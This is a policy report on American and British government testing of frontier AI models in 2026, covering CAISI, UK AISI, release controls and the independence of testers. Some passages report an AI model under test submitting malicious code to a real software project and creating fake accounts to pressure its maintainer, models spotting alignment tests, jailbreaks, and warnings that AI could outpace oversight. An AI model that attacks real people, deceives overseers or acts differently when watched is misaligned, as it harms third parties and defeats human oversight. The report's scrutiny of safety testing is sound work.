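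OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 and had been showing officials what the model could do since before Anthropic's models went offline. Two White House offices, for cyber and for science policy, asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman on 24 June, and sources cited by Tom's Hardware say Lutnick warned him not to release the model publicly without agencies' approval.

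OpenAI agreed, though Altman told employees that this was not the company's "preferred long term model". CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited release. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the launch a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", although Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable a week earlier.

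### Too little expertise, or too little attention to it?

A government with too few experts of its own might rely on companies' accounts, learn of dangers late, treat similar cases differently and let people with political access take the place of experts. All four happened to some extent in 2026, but they could also have happened in a government that had good testers and ignored them. Hiring more experts would help if the problem was a shortage, but if the government ignored the experts it had, they need a guaranteed role in the decision.

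| Decision | Who had tested the model | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict Mythos Preview, 7 April | Anthropic and some early partners | Anthropic |
| Control Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Anthropic, CAISI, UK AISI, private testers and Amazon | Lutnick signed; Bessent and White House officials took part |
| Lift the controls, 30 June | Anthropic and CAISI, including the new safeguards | Commerce, under pressure from Bessent and the White House chief of staff |
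| Limit GPT-5.6, late June | OpenAI; officials had previewed it | OpenAI, at the White House's request |
| Release GPT-5.6 widely, 9 July | OpenAI and CAISI | Formally OpenAI; by some accounts, with the government's clearance |

In April most of the government depended on Anthropic's account. By June officials had a second source, but it was another company, Amazon. Amazon knew a lot about security and was right to report what it had found. But it also invested in Anthropic and sold its models, and nobody should have had to guess how those interests affected its judgment. A shortage of experts can't fully explain why Amazon's report carried so much weight, because CAISI had access to Fable, had apparently just tested it, and could easily have compared a few prompts across several models. The evidence on the June order fits the government ignoring its experts better than it fits the government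 lacking them, unless CAISI gave a warning that nobody has disclosed.

Weak capacity explains the slow start better. Herzog and colleagues observe that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, and some of Anthropic's partners had the model weeks before the announcement. CISA's staff losses also left it with fewer people to help organisations prepare. Yet Anthropic had briefed the agency in April, so for the next two months CISA mainly lacked the model and instructions for using it, which more analysts would not have supplied. Officials did better with GPT-5.6, which they saw before its launch, although CAISI had not grown in the intervening weeks.

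The cause of the government's inconsistency is harder to identify. It ordered one company to withdraw a model, then asked another to delay one. It took no action against weaker models that could do what Amazon had demonstrated. An administration official defended this, saying the other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, which is coherent if the government was worried about the model's full ability and not the examples in the report. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) points out that the order also clashed with the president's own programme to sell American AI to allies. *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, by Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, describes growing confusion in the industry about what the government wanted to review.

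Much of this came from the lack of an agreed standard, which would have hampered even excellent testers. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. Amazon's technique would probably score very low for the ability gained but high for ease of discovery, since it was little more than a request to fix code. Officials would still have to decide how to weigh the two. A scale written by the companies might also favour leaving models on sale, so the government would need people able to challenge it.

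Political access seems to have mattered most in June. Jassy could raise a technical finding directly with Bessent, the treasury secretary, and the order followed about a day later. Access also helped Anthropic when Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed Commerce to work with the company on restoring its models. Both episodes could have happened even with experts in government. Transformer counts CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington, but says the problem is that no law obliges officials or companies to listen to them.

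CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before its wide release, so by July officials had at least given the center a role, but they had not committed to keeping it in that role. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. In October the Pentagon's Emil Michael was still describing export controls as a way to restrain AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). That threat gives developers good reason to stay on friendly terms with senior officials, whatever CAISI concludes about their models.

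## Can a government team match the companies' own testers? The British record

British officials had test results to act on within a week of Anthropic's Mythos announcement. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile from May 2026. Two days later, the technology secretary and the security minister warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were becoming able to do work that used to require rare expertise. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*, they cited the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence"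 than any earlier model. On 21 April, almost a week after the letter, the US Treasury was still negotiating for access.

So a government can get a useful technical answer quickly. It is harder to tell whether its testers are as good as the companies' own, partly because the companies decide what the government's testers can see.

### A start-up inside a ministry

The institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year, and recalls that the pace of development had surprised even them. He announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the jobs of testing advanced models, researching AI safety and sharing what it learned.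 When the institute changed its name in 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament that ministers had to consider risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science ministry, so it has no legal independence from ministers, but it describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government". In practice this mostly means it can hire people who would not normally join the civil service. Civil-service posts usually go through a slow open competition, although the commission that oversees hiring can allow exceptions for urgent specialist work. Many recruits come from AI companies for what some of them call a "tour of duty". By 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations teams, and priority access to Britain's public supercomputers.

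The institute's leaders come from AI research and national security, the two fields that a weapons test has to combine. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in May 2026, had been the chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, once ran OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Leung's advisory role may matter as much as the technical one, because it gives the institute's findings a route to the prime minister. By contrast, CAISI's head reportedly took no part in the first American discussions about withdrawing Fable 5.

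Companies give the institute access to their models by agreement. The institute says it has "privileged access" to how companies develop their models, but the New York Times found that its researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained. These could both be true if companies discuss their safeguards but not their training data. Training information matters because, if a new model scores poorly on virology, a tester would want to know whether the developer deliberately removed virology papers from the training data or the model just has a weakness that the next version might not have.

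### What the biology and cyber teams measure

The chemical and biological team tests models first on written questions and then on experimental plans, and it checks some of the answers in a laboratory. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) summarizes its first two years of results. Models first matched PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024. By late 2025 the best models beat the experts by up to 60% on those questions and by up to 90% at advising on failed laboratory experiments. In late 2024 models began to write laboratory protocols that specialists judged accurate, and the institute later confirmed in a laboratory that such protocols were workable.

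The team also found that novices with a model were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus. This is close to the roughly fourfold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured. The two studies measured different things, but together they are strong evidence that models help beginners plan. Most beginners could still fail, though, because if 2% succeed with the internet alone, a fivefold increase would raise that to 10%.

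Planning is only part of the work, and the institute reported that novices with access to a model could also succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. This shows that a model's help can be enough for some people. The randomized trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is still the better evidence on uplift, and it found no clear difference. The institute's results are consistent with that trial if the models of 2025 were better at writing plans than at helping a beginner whose cells had died.

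One of the cyber team's tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first entry to full control. A skilled human hacker would need about 20 hours to complete it. In the institute's April 2026 evaluation, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

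Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. More importantly, no earlier model had finished at all. The simulated network had no security staff to notice and remove the intruder, so the result is better evidence about small, poorly defended companies than about banks.

The institute is best known for measuring the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, where length is its experts' estimate of how long a task would take a skilled person. Testers run a model on tasks of many lengths and find the length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level. Repeating this for successive models gives a trend. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute at first found this length doubling every eight months, but that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to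 under five months. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister told Parliament in September that the length had doubled every five months since late 2024 and that the newest models were well ahead of this trend.

The difference between eight months and five adds up over time, as the table shows for a model that can complete a one-hour task today.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
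|---|---|---|
| Eight months | 2.8 hours | 8 hours |
| Five months | 5.3 hours | 28 hours |

An official who planned two years ahead with the older figure would underestimate the models by a factor of about three and a half. The measure has weaknesses, since it depends on the choice of tasks and on estimates of human working time, and real attackers face defenders. But it gave ministers a warning they could use. Later reports of real attacks are at least consistent with that warning. Woollacott reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

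The AI Security Institute also found that two recent Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking ability as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. When a closed model shows a new hacking skill, governments therefore have roughly half a year before criminals can download something similar. Developers have little commercial reason to measure this gap, but it is very useful to a government deciding how fast hospitals must repair their software.

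### Did the public testers find things the companies had missed?

Some of the best evidence that government teams matched the companies' own testers comes from the companies. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025), OpenAI reported that the British team had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. It also reported that the US team, CAISI, had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's own testers had missed before launch. The flaws could have let an attacker take over the systems the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed both within one business day. The British team's findings were partly due to OpenAI's help, since the company had shared non-public details of its safeguards.

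*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. According to The Star, the institute's testers have found major gaps in every leading model they examined, and in spring 2026 they got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. But university researchers with no special access also find vulnerabilities regularly, so the number found is a poor measure of skill.

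The time testers need to get past a model's safeguards is more informative. The institute reported in 2025 that its experts took about ten minutes to find a general way past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Because the same team did both tests, the difference suggests that the second model's safeguards were better. A developer can time attacks on its own models, but not easily on a rival's unreleased model. A public team can test several companies' models and tell ministers which safeguards are weakest.

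The institute can also miss weaknesses. Neither it nor the other testers found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Amazon's researchers found a narrower one within days of the launch. Ministers should therefore take "we found no universal jailbreak" to mean that such an attack is hard, though someone may still manage one.

In 2026, UK AISI published a result on Mythos Preview. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 for American officials, who had by then reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI was closer to the decision, but outsiders such as a foreign hospital or an independent scientist could learn much more from the British work.

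### The test that reached a real software project

In July 2026 the institute lost control of one of its tests. It was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

Its staff stopped all the relevant work, investigated, and published their findings in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). They replayed the scenario. Because the model might have thought the target was part of the exercise, they told it that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, but it attacked just as often. When they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic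 called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

Scale AI's chemistry questions had already shown that models often recognise a harmful use and then answer anyway. The July replays found a similar gap between what a model says and what it does when it acts on its own. A weapons test that asks a model whether a task is dangerous therefore provides little evidence about what it will do when given the task. In the replays, however, the model may not have believed the testers when they told it the maintainer was real. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

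The episode reflects less well on the institute's own security. Narayan told Parliament that thorough monitoring and best practice, as advised by the government's own National Cyber Security Centre, would "almost certainly" have prevented this and the similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. The institute has since tightened limits on internet access and begun to isolate its test systems more strongly, and it is introducing monitoring of tests as they run.

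All three organisations, including the public testers, made comparable mistakes in containment. A government that wants to test dangerous models needs engineers who can build a secure test environment and scientists who can write a good test. It can't assume that public employees will be more careful just because they have no product to sell.

### When a model suspects a test

Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them, a problem that careful containment doesn't solve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it deceives its user.

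A model that considers whether it is being tested may not behave differently as a result, but the tester can no longer assume that it doesn't. Suppose a model behaves well in all 500 scenarios that a tester runs. At face value, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad behaviour is below about 0.6%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of those scenarios, only 20 of them resemble ordinary use, and 20 clean results can't rule out a rate as high as 14%. The tester would need 12,500 scenarios to get 500 in which the model didn't suspect a test. Even that might not be enough, since a model could suspect a test without writing so in its reasoning.

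A model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines some results more than others. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it suspected a test. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test might hold back. Most of the institute's important findings on hacking and biology are demonstrations of ability, so they remain valid. Reassuring findings, from the institute or anyone else, are weaker than they look. The companies' testers have no obvious solution either, though they can examine how a model behaves with real customers, which gives them a comparison that the institute lacks.

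### Access that Washington could interrupt

The institute's dependence on companies for access to their models became obvious in September 2026. Early that month Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded it from a model's pre-release tests. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the week before, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 22 September the two companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reportedly without British testing.

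The companies were acting at least partly on a request from the White House's cyber office, which had asked both of them to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Washington's priority is understandable, but British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and a delay in British testing leaves them less time to repair it. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, had already noted British fears that only Washington would review frontier models.

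The White House gave way within three weeks. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would keep its early access, after working closely with the US government, and said he was "very confident" that it would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The institute has had early access in at least one case since then, testing Mythos 5.2 before its November release.

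This complicates the case for a British access law. A legal right to see models would help if a company refused access for its own reasons. But if the White House asked an American company to refuse, the company would have to choose which government to disobey, and Britain might not win. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), published by PoliticsHome that October, described the institute as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China while "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. The institute's usefulness to ministers depends on good relations with companies that many MPs now want to regulate.

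### The letter to the prime minister

The institute's directors warned the prime minister on 29 November that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes these passages.

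Burnham had the institute publish the four-page letter the next day, shortly before he discussed it with a committee of MPs. Few technical offices get that kind of attention. The letter's figures on cyber tasks come from the institute's own tests, and it could defend them if any company disputed them. It has much less independent evidence about how much research AI does inside OpenAI or Anthropic, because only the companies can observe that directly. On self-improvement, the institute is therefore giving British ministers an expert reading of evidence that comes largely from the companies.

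That reading is still useful, because without it a minister would have to choose between a chief executive who says the danger is close and a rival who says it isn't. The directors were also open about their uncertainty, which a minister needs to know about before deciding on something as costly as a limit on development. But the institute could not confirm the most important trend in its letter the way it confirmed Mythos's hacking ability.

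### Would it work in another country?

The British record suggests that a public team can match the companies' skill in hacking tests and in finding weaknesses in safeguards, and can come close in biology. The British team reached this level in less than three years. It falls well behind the companies where the evidence is internal to them, such as training data, early versions of a model or records of what customers ask.

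Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies like the institute in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Leung travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the following year. Burnham has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The Prime Minister's Office says the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

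Others can reuse the institute's methods. The institute gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and safety non-profits around the world have adopted its tools. A new office could copy its measurement of cyber tasks fairly easily, but would need its own confidential questions on weapons.

Britain's circumstances are harder to copy. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the institute could recruit experienced researchers who already lived there. GCHQ could lend people who understood attackers and already worked closely with the Americans. Sunak backed the project personally and could get three chief executives to meet with him. Britain still lost access to several leading models for part of September. Most of the other ten countries have less influence in Washington and fewer AI researchers to hire, and they would probably wait longer for access or never get it.

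They could still test models whose weights are public. A country that did only this would learn about each new hacking ability roughly four to seven months after it first appeared in a closed model. That is too late to affect a launch, but early enough to tell a local power company what a criminal who downloaded the same model could do to its network.

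## Can a public testing body stay independent?

Government testers as skilled as the companies' own can still be of little use if a minister can suppress an awkward result, or if the testers hope to work for the company whose model they are testing. Even if nobody lies, a director may quietly drop a test that would annoy the president's staff, and a tester may give a future employer the benefit of the doubt.

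Some political direction of a testing body is legitimate. Elected officials should decide which risks the country accepts, and they can reasonably tell the body to look at nerve agents first. They go too far when they decide what a test found or publish only the results they like.

Regulatory capture means that a body whose job is to protect the public comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture rarely requires bribery, because officials get their information from the industry, spend their days with its staff and may want jobs there. CAISI and UK AISI don't regulate anyone, but they are at least as dependent on the industry as a regulator is, because a company that dislikes their work can stop sending them models.

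### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 inside NIST, the standards agency, and Congress never passed a law to establish it. A later commerce secretary could therefore change its name, tasks and leader without asking Congress.

In February 2025 Axios reported that the Trump administration was targeting the institute in its mass firing of probationary employees. A week earlier Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and the institute's staff had not been invited. Axios could not tell whether officials objected to the institute's subject or found recent hires easiest to dismiss. Either way, the threat gave an engineer with an offer from a company a good reason to accept it, even though the threat later passed.

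That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the word "safety" from the centre's name. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept the job of testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, now described as "demonstrable risks". It also became industry's "primary point of contact" in government, with a duty to help companies write voluntary standards and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

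An office that has to promote an industry has a reason to be lenient with it. The United States had this problem with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. CAISI's conflict is milder because it can't license anything. But a government that badly wants its AI companies to win could make its own testers lenient even if no company asked.

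In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director. Transformer reports that the White House had him removed four days into the job, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post account that officials acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the department's milder account at the time, which was that Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when it picked someone else. Whether he had properly started matters less than why he lost the job.

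His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. On 5 May, Fall announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, calling "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential. Six days later, the Reuters reporter Courtney Rozen found that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website. Fall resigned in July, after less than three months.

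Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the centre's acting head. He came from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering (NIST, 2026), so the objection that lost Burns the job does not apply to him. But he also has to run the rest of NIST, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

The latest name change was mostly cosmetic. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump ordered the government on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are worded almost exactly as they were in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

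### What the publication halt stopped

In June 2026, Trump administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the president's new order on frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to the Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed sources.

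Some coverage exaggerated what the public was losing. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, credits CAISI with a "public track record of more than forty evaluations". The number seems to come from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which reports more than 40 *completed* evaluations. Some of these were of unreleased models, so CAISI could hardly have published them.

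The websites of NIST and UK AISI point to about eight published evaluations of particular models, five of them from before the halt.

| Date | Model | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (with UK AISI) | United States |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 (with UK AISI) | United States |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
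| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| *June 2026* | *Officials order the halt* | |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | China |
| August 2026 or later | GLM-5.3 | China |

CAISI had published about one in eight of its evaluations by June. Both of its published reports on American models date from the last weeks of the Biden administration. It had apparently gone about 18 months without publishing another when officials told it to stop.

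The table also shows that the halt was only partial. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November said the centre "has stopped publishing its research", but that is too broad. Besides the Chinese evaluations, the centre has since issued guidance on handling incidents during tests and a draft guide to measuring uplift, open for comment until 22 February 2027. Either the order covered only American models, or officials soon relaxed it for Chinese ones. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

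Nothing suggests that the published results are wrong. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the Chinese model roughly as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. That fits UK AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap. CAISI also noted that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese models, which it probably would have left out if it were writing propaganda.

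But accurate reports can still mislead readers if officials choose which ones to release. A hospital manager can learn from the same assessment that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, but can't look up a full CAISI report on the weaknesses of the American model the hospital already uses.

### Should the centre publish?

The Journal's sources linked the halt to fears that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Published scores can help an attacker choose a model, and a report on a weak safeguard is dangerous until the developer has fixed it. In June, the NSA and other agencies had just begun to design a classified testing process. A pause of a few weeks was reasonable while they agreed on what had to stay secret, but that doesn't explain six months of silence.

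Rivalry between offices may also have been a reason to stop the reports, since stopping them would have made CAISI less visible. Some officials told the Journal that the president's order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the newspaper described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Outsiders have only anonymous accounts to go on, so they can't tell how much this rivalry mattered.

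Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". In his letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he accepts that the NSA's expertise is critical and asks that the two offices work together. He argues that published findings help outside researchers and companies build better tests, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek's security flaws helps American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The July reports largely met his concern about Chinese models, but did much less for researchers who want to know how CAISI judges the most capable models, nearly all of which are American.

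NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) illustrates what those researchers gain from publication. The two institutes ran Kimi K3 on the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview was the first to finish. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes also acknowledge that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on a single set of 41 tasks. Because the assessment is public, readers can discount the results accordingly.

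The Kimi K3 report also weakens the security argument, because it shows roughly how good American models are at hacking without teaching anyone to hack. UK AISI had already done the same for Mythos Preview in April. There is a strong case for keeping test questions secret and for delaying a report until the developer has repaired its safeguards, but not for publishing nothing about American models.

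### Who the centre answers to

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science director. Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, so White House control probably began around the time Burns lost his job. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, two former officials gave a looser account, saying that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

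The events of June are the best argument for the move. Although CAISI sat in the department that signed the order against Fable 5, its head had no part in the first discussions. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where officials make decisions about AI. Others argue that the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

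Critics fear that officials could alter or mute a public testing body's findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" who serve the public. Nobody has reported an altered finding. The fear of muting has more support, because Cairncross, for whom the three officials would work, was among those who ordered their office to stop publishing.

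Both sides have a point, because influence and independence depend on different arrangements. UK AISI's Jade Leung advises the prime minister, and the institute still publishes. A president could likewise take advice from a CAISSI scientist without letting White House staff decide which reports are published or who keeps their job. The plan that The Information described goes further by putting the centre's leaders under political appointees. Those appointees may also change. In November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was in line to take over Cairncross's office temporarily. If he did, part of a civilian testing centre would answer to the head of American intelligence, who has even more reason to keep results secret.

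### Testers who come from the companies

Frontier developers employ most of the people who have ever worked on a frontier model. A government that wants testers who can draw out a model's full capabilities has to hire from these companies or train its own staff, whom the companies will then try to recruit. If it refuses anyone with industry ties, it ends up with testers a developer can easily mislead.

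Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended until he left in 2021. He then founded a non-profit whose testing team examined GPT-4 before its release and later became METR. Few civil servants have seen model testing as a developer, an outside evaluator and a government official. A determined critic could still see a conflict of interest, since his office tests the models of his former employer and its rivals.

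Burns and Christiano had much the same background, but the administration kept Christiano and removed Burns. Officials reportedly objected to Anthropic specifically, because they were already quarrelling with the company. A new director straight from Anthropic would have been a legitimate worry in April 2026, when the company had just announced Mythos Preview, but a fair rule on conflicts of interest would apply equally to former employees of OpenAI or Google.

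Staff also leave public testing bodies for AI companies. CAISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* mentions someone who helped set up the British institute and is now founding an AI start-up in San Francisco. Such moves can spread good testing practices, because former government testers know what a serious test looks like. But they also know how the government tests, and could help a company do well on those tests without making its model any safer.

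UK AISI is in some ways closer to the industry than CAISI is. It has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications, and it works with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere under wider government agreements. These arrangements give it some of the inside information that public testers usually lack, but its researchers also write papers with employees of a company whose models they test.

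So far this closeness doesn't seem to have made the institute's testers timid. Transformer found that the developers' documentation for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. The companies decide what to list, so this is a poor measure of CAISI's work, but it shows that testers with industry backgrounds still find flaws. Companies welcome that kind of criticism, though, because they can fix a flaw before launch. Advising ministers that a particular model should not go on sale would be a harder test of the institute's independence, and there is no public record that it has done so. Its directors came closest in their November letter to the prime minister, but they warned about the whole industry, not one company's product.

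### Matt Clifford and the limits of recusal

Recusal, or staying out of decisions in which one has a personal interest, works well when conflicts are rare. American ethics rules normally keep new federal employees out of specific matters involving anyone they worked for in the past year, unless an ethics official makes an exception. If Burns had left Anthropic within that time, he would have needed an exception to work on Mythos, the most important model of his first weeks. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a director who stays out of matters involving one of them misses a large part of the job.

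Britain had a dispute over recusal in September 2026. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. He took a role at Anthropic and intended to remain ARIA's chair. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, calls the Anthropic job "a global lobbying role" and holding both positions "a clear conflict of interest".

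ARIA doesn't test models for the government, but Onwurah's questions to the AI minister would apply to a body that does. She asked what assessment officials had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, even by accident. She also asked whether any conflict is too serious for recusal to solve. Clifford's may well be, because much of ARIA's research involves AI. A chair who left the room whenever AI came up would miss much of the agency's business, and would still know what it planned to fund.

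### What would protect the testers

A fixed term for the director would make a dismissal more conspicuous, but it would give limited protection against what happened to Burns. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, yet President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer from that post in August 2025, about 18 months into her term, after a weak jobs report. Congress could restrict the grounds for dismissal, although the Supreme Court has limited its power to do this for the heads of agencies.

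Transformer argues that a legal basis would help insulate CAISI from political influence. A law could stop a commerce secretary from single-handedly rewriting the centre's mission, but it wouldn't guarantee staff or attention. Congress created the White House's pandemic office by law, but the administration still removed everyone from it. UK AISI has no law of its own, but ministers have let it publish. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense departments, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth. Moving it would change the pressures on the centre more than reduce them, because the Energy Department's laboratories have partnerships with AI companies and the Pentagon buys those companies' products.

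A duty to publish looks more promising. The Bureau of Labor Statistics kept releasing job figures after McEntarfer's dismissal, and it announces its release dates in advance, so people would notice a missing report. CAISI could keep a similar public register that records each evaluation when it starts and names the model once it is on sale. It could then publish a summary within perhaps 90 days, leaving out only details that cleared outside scientists confirm are dangerous. The public would know what happened to the other 35 or so evaluations.

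The main drawback of a duty to publish is that developers might show the tester less. CAISI now gives them its results in confidence, and they take part by choice. The duty would have to leave developers time to fix problems before publication, and it would work better alongside a legal right of access. Joint reports with another country offer some extra protection, since an American official who wanted to change a number in the Kimi K3 report would have had to persuade the British as well.

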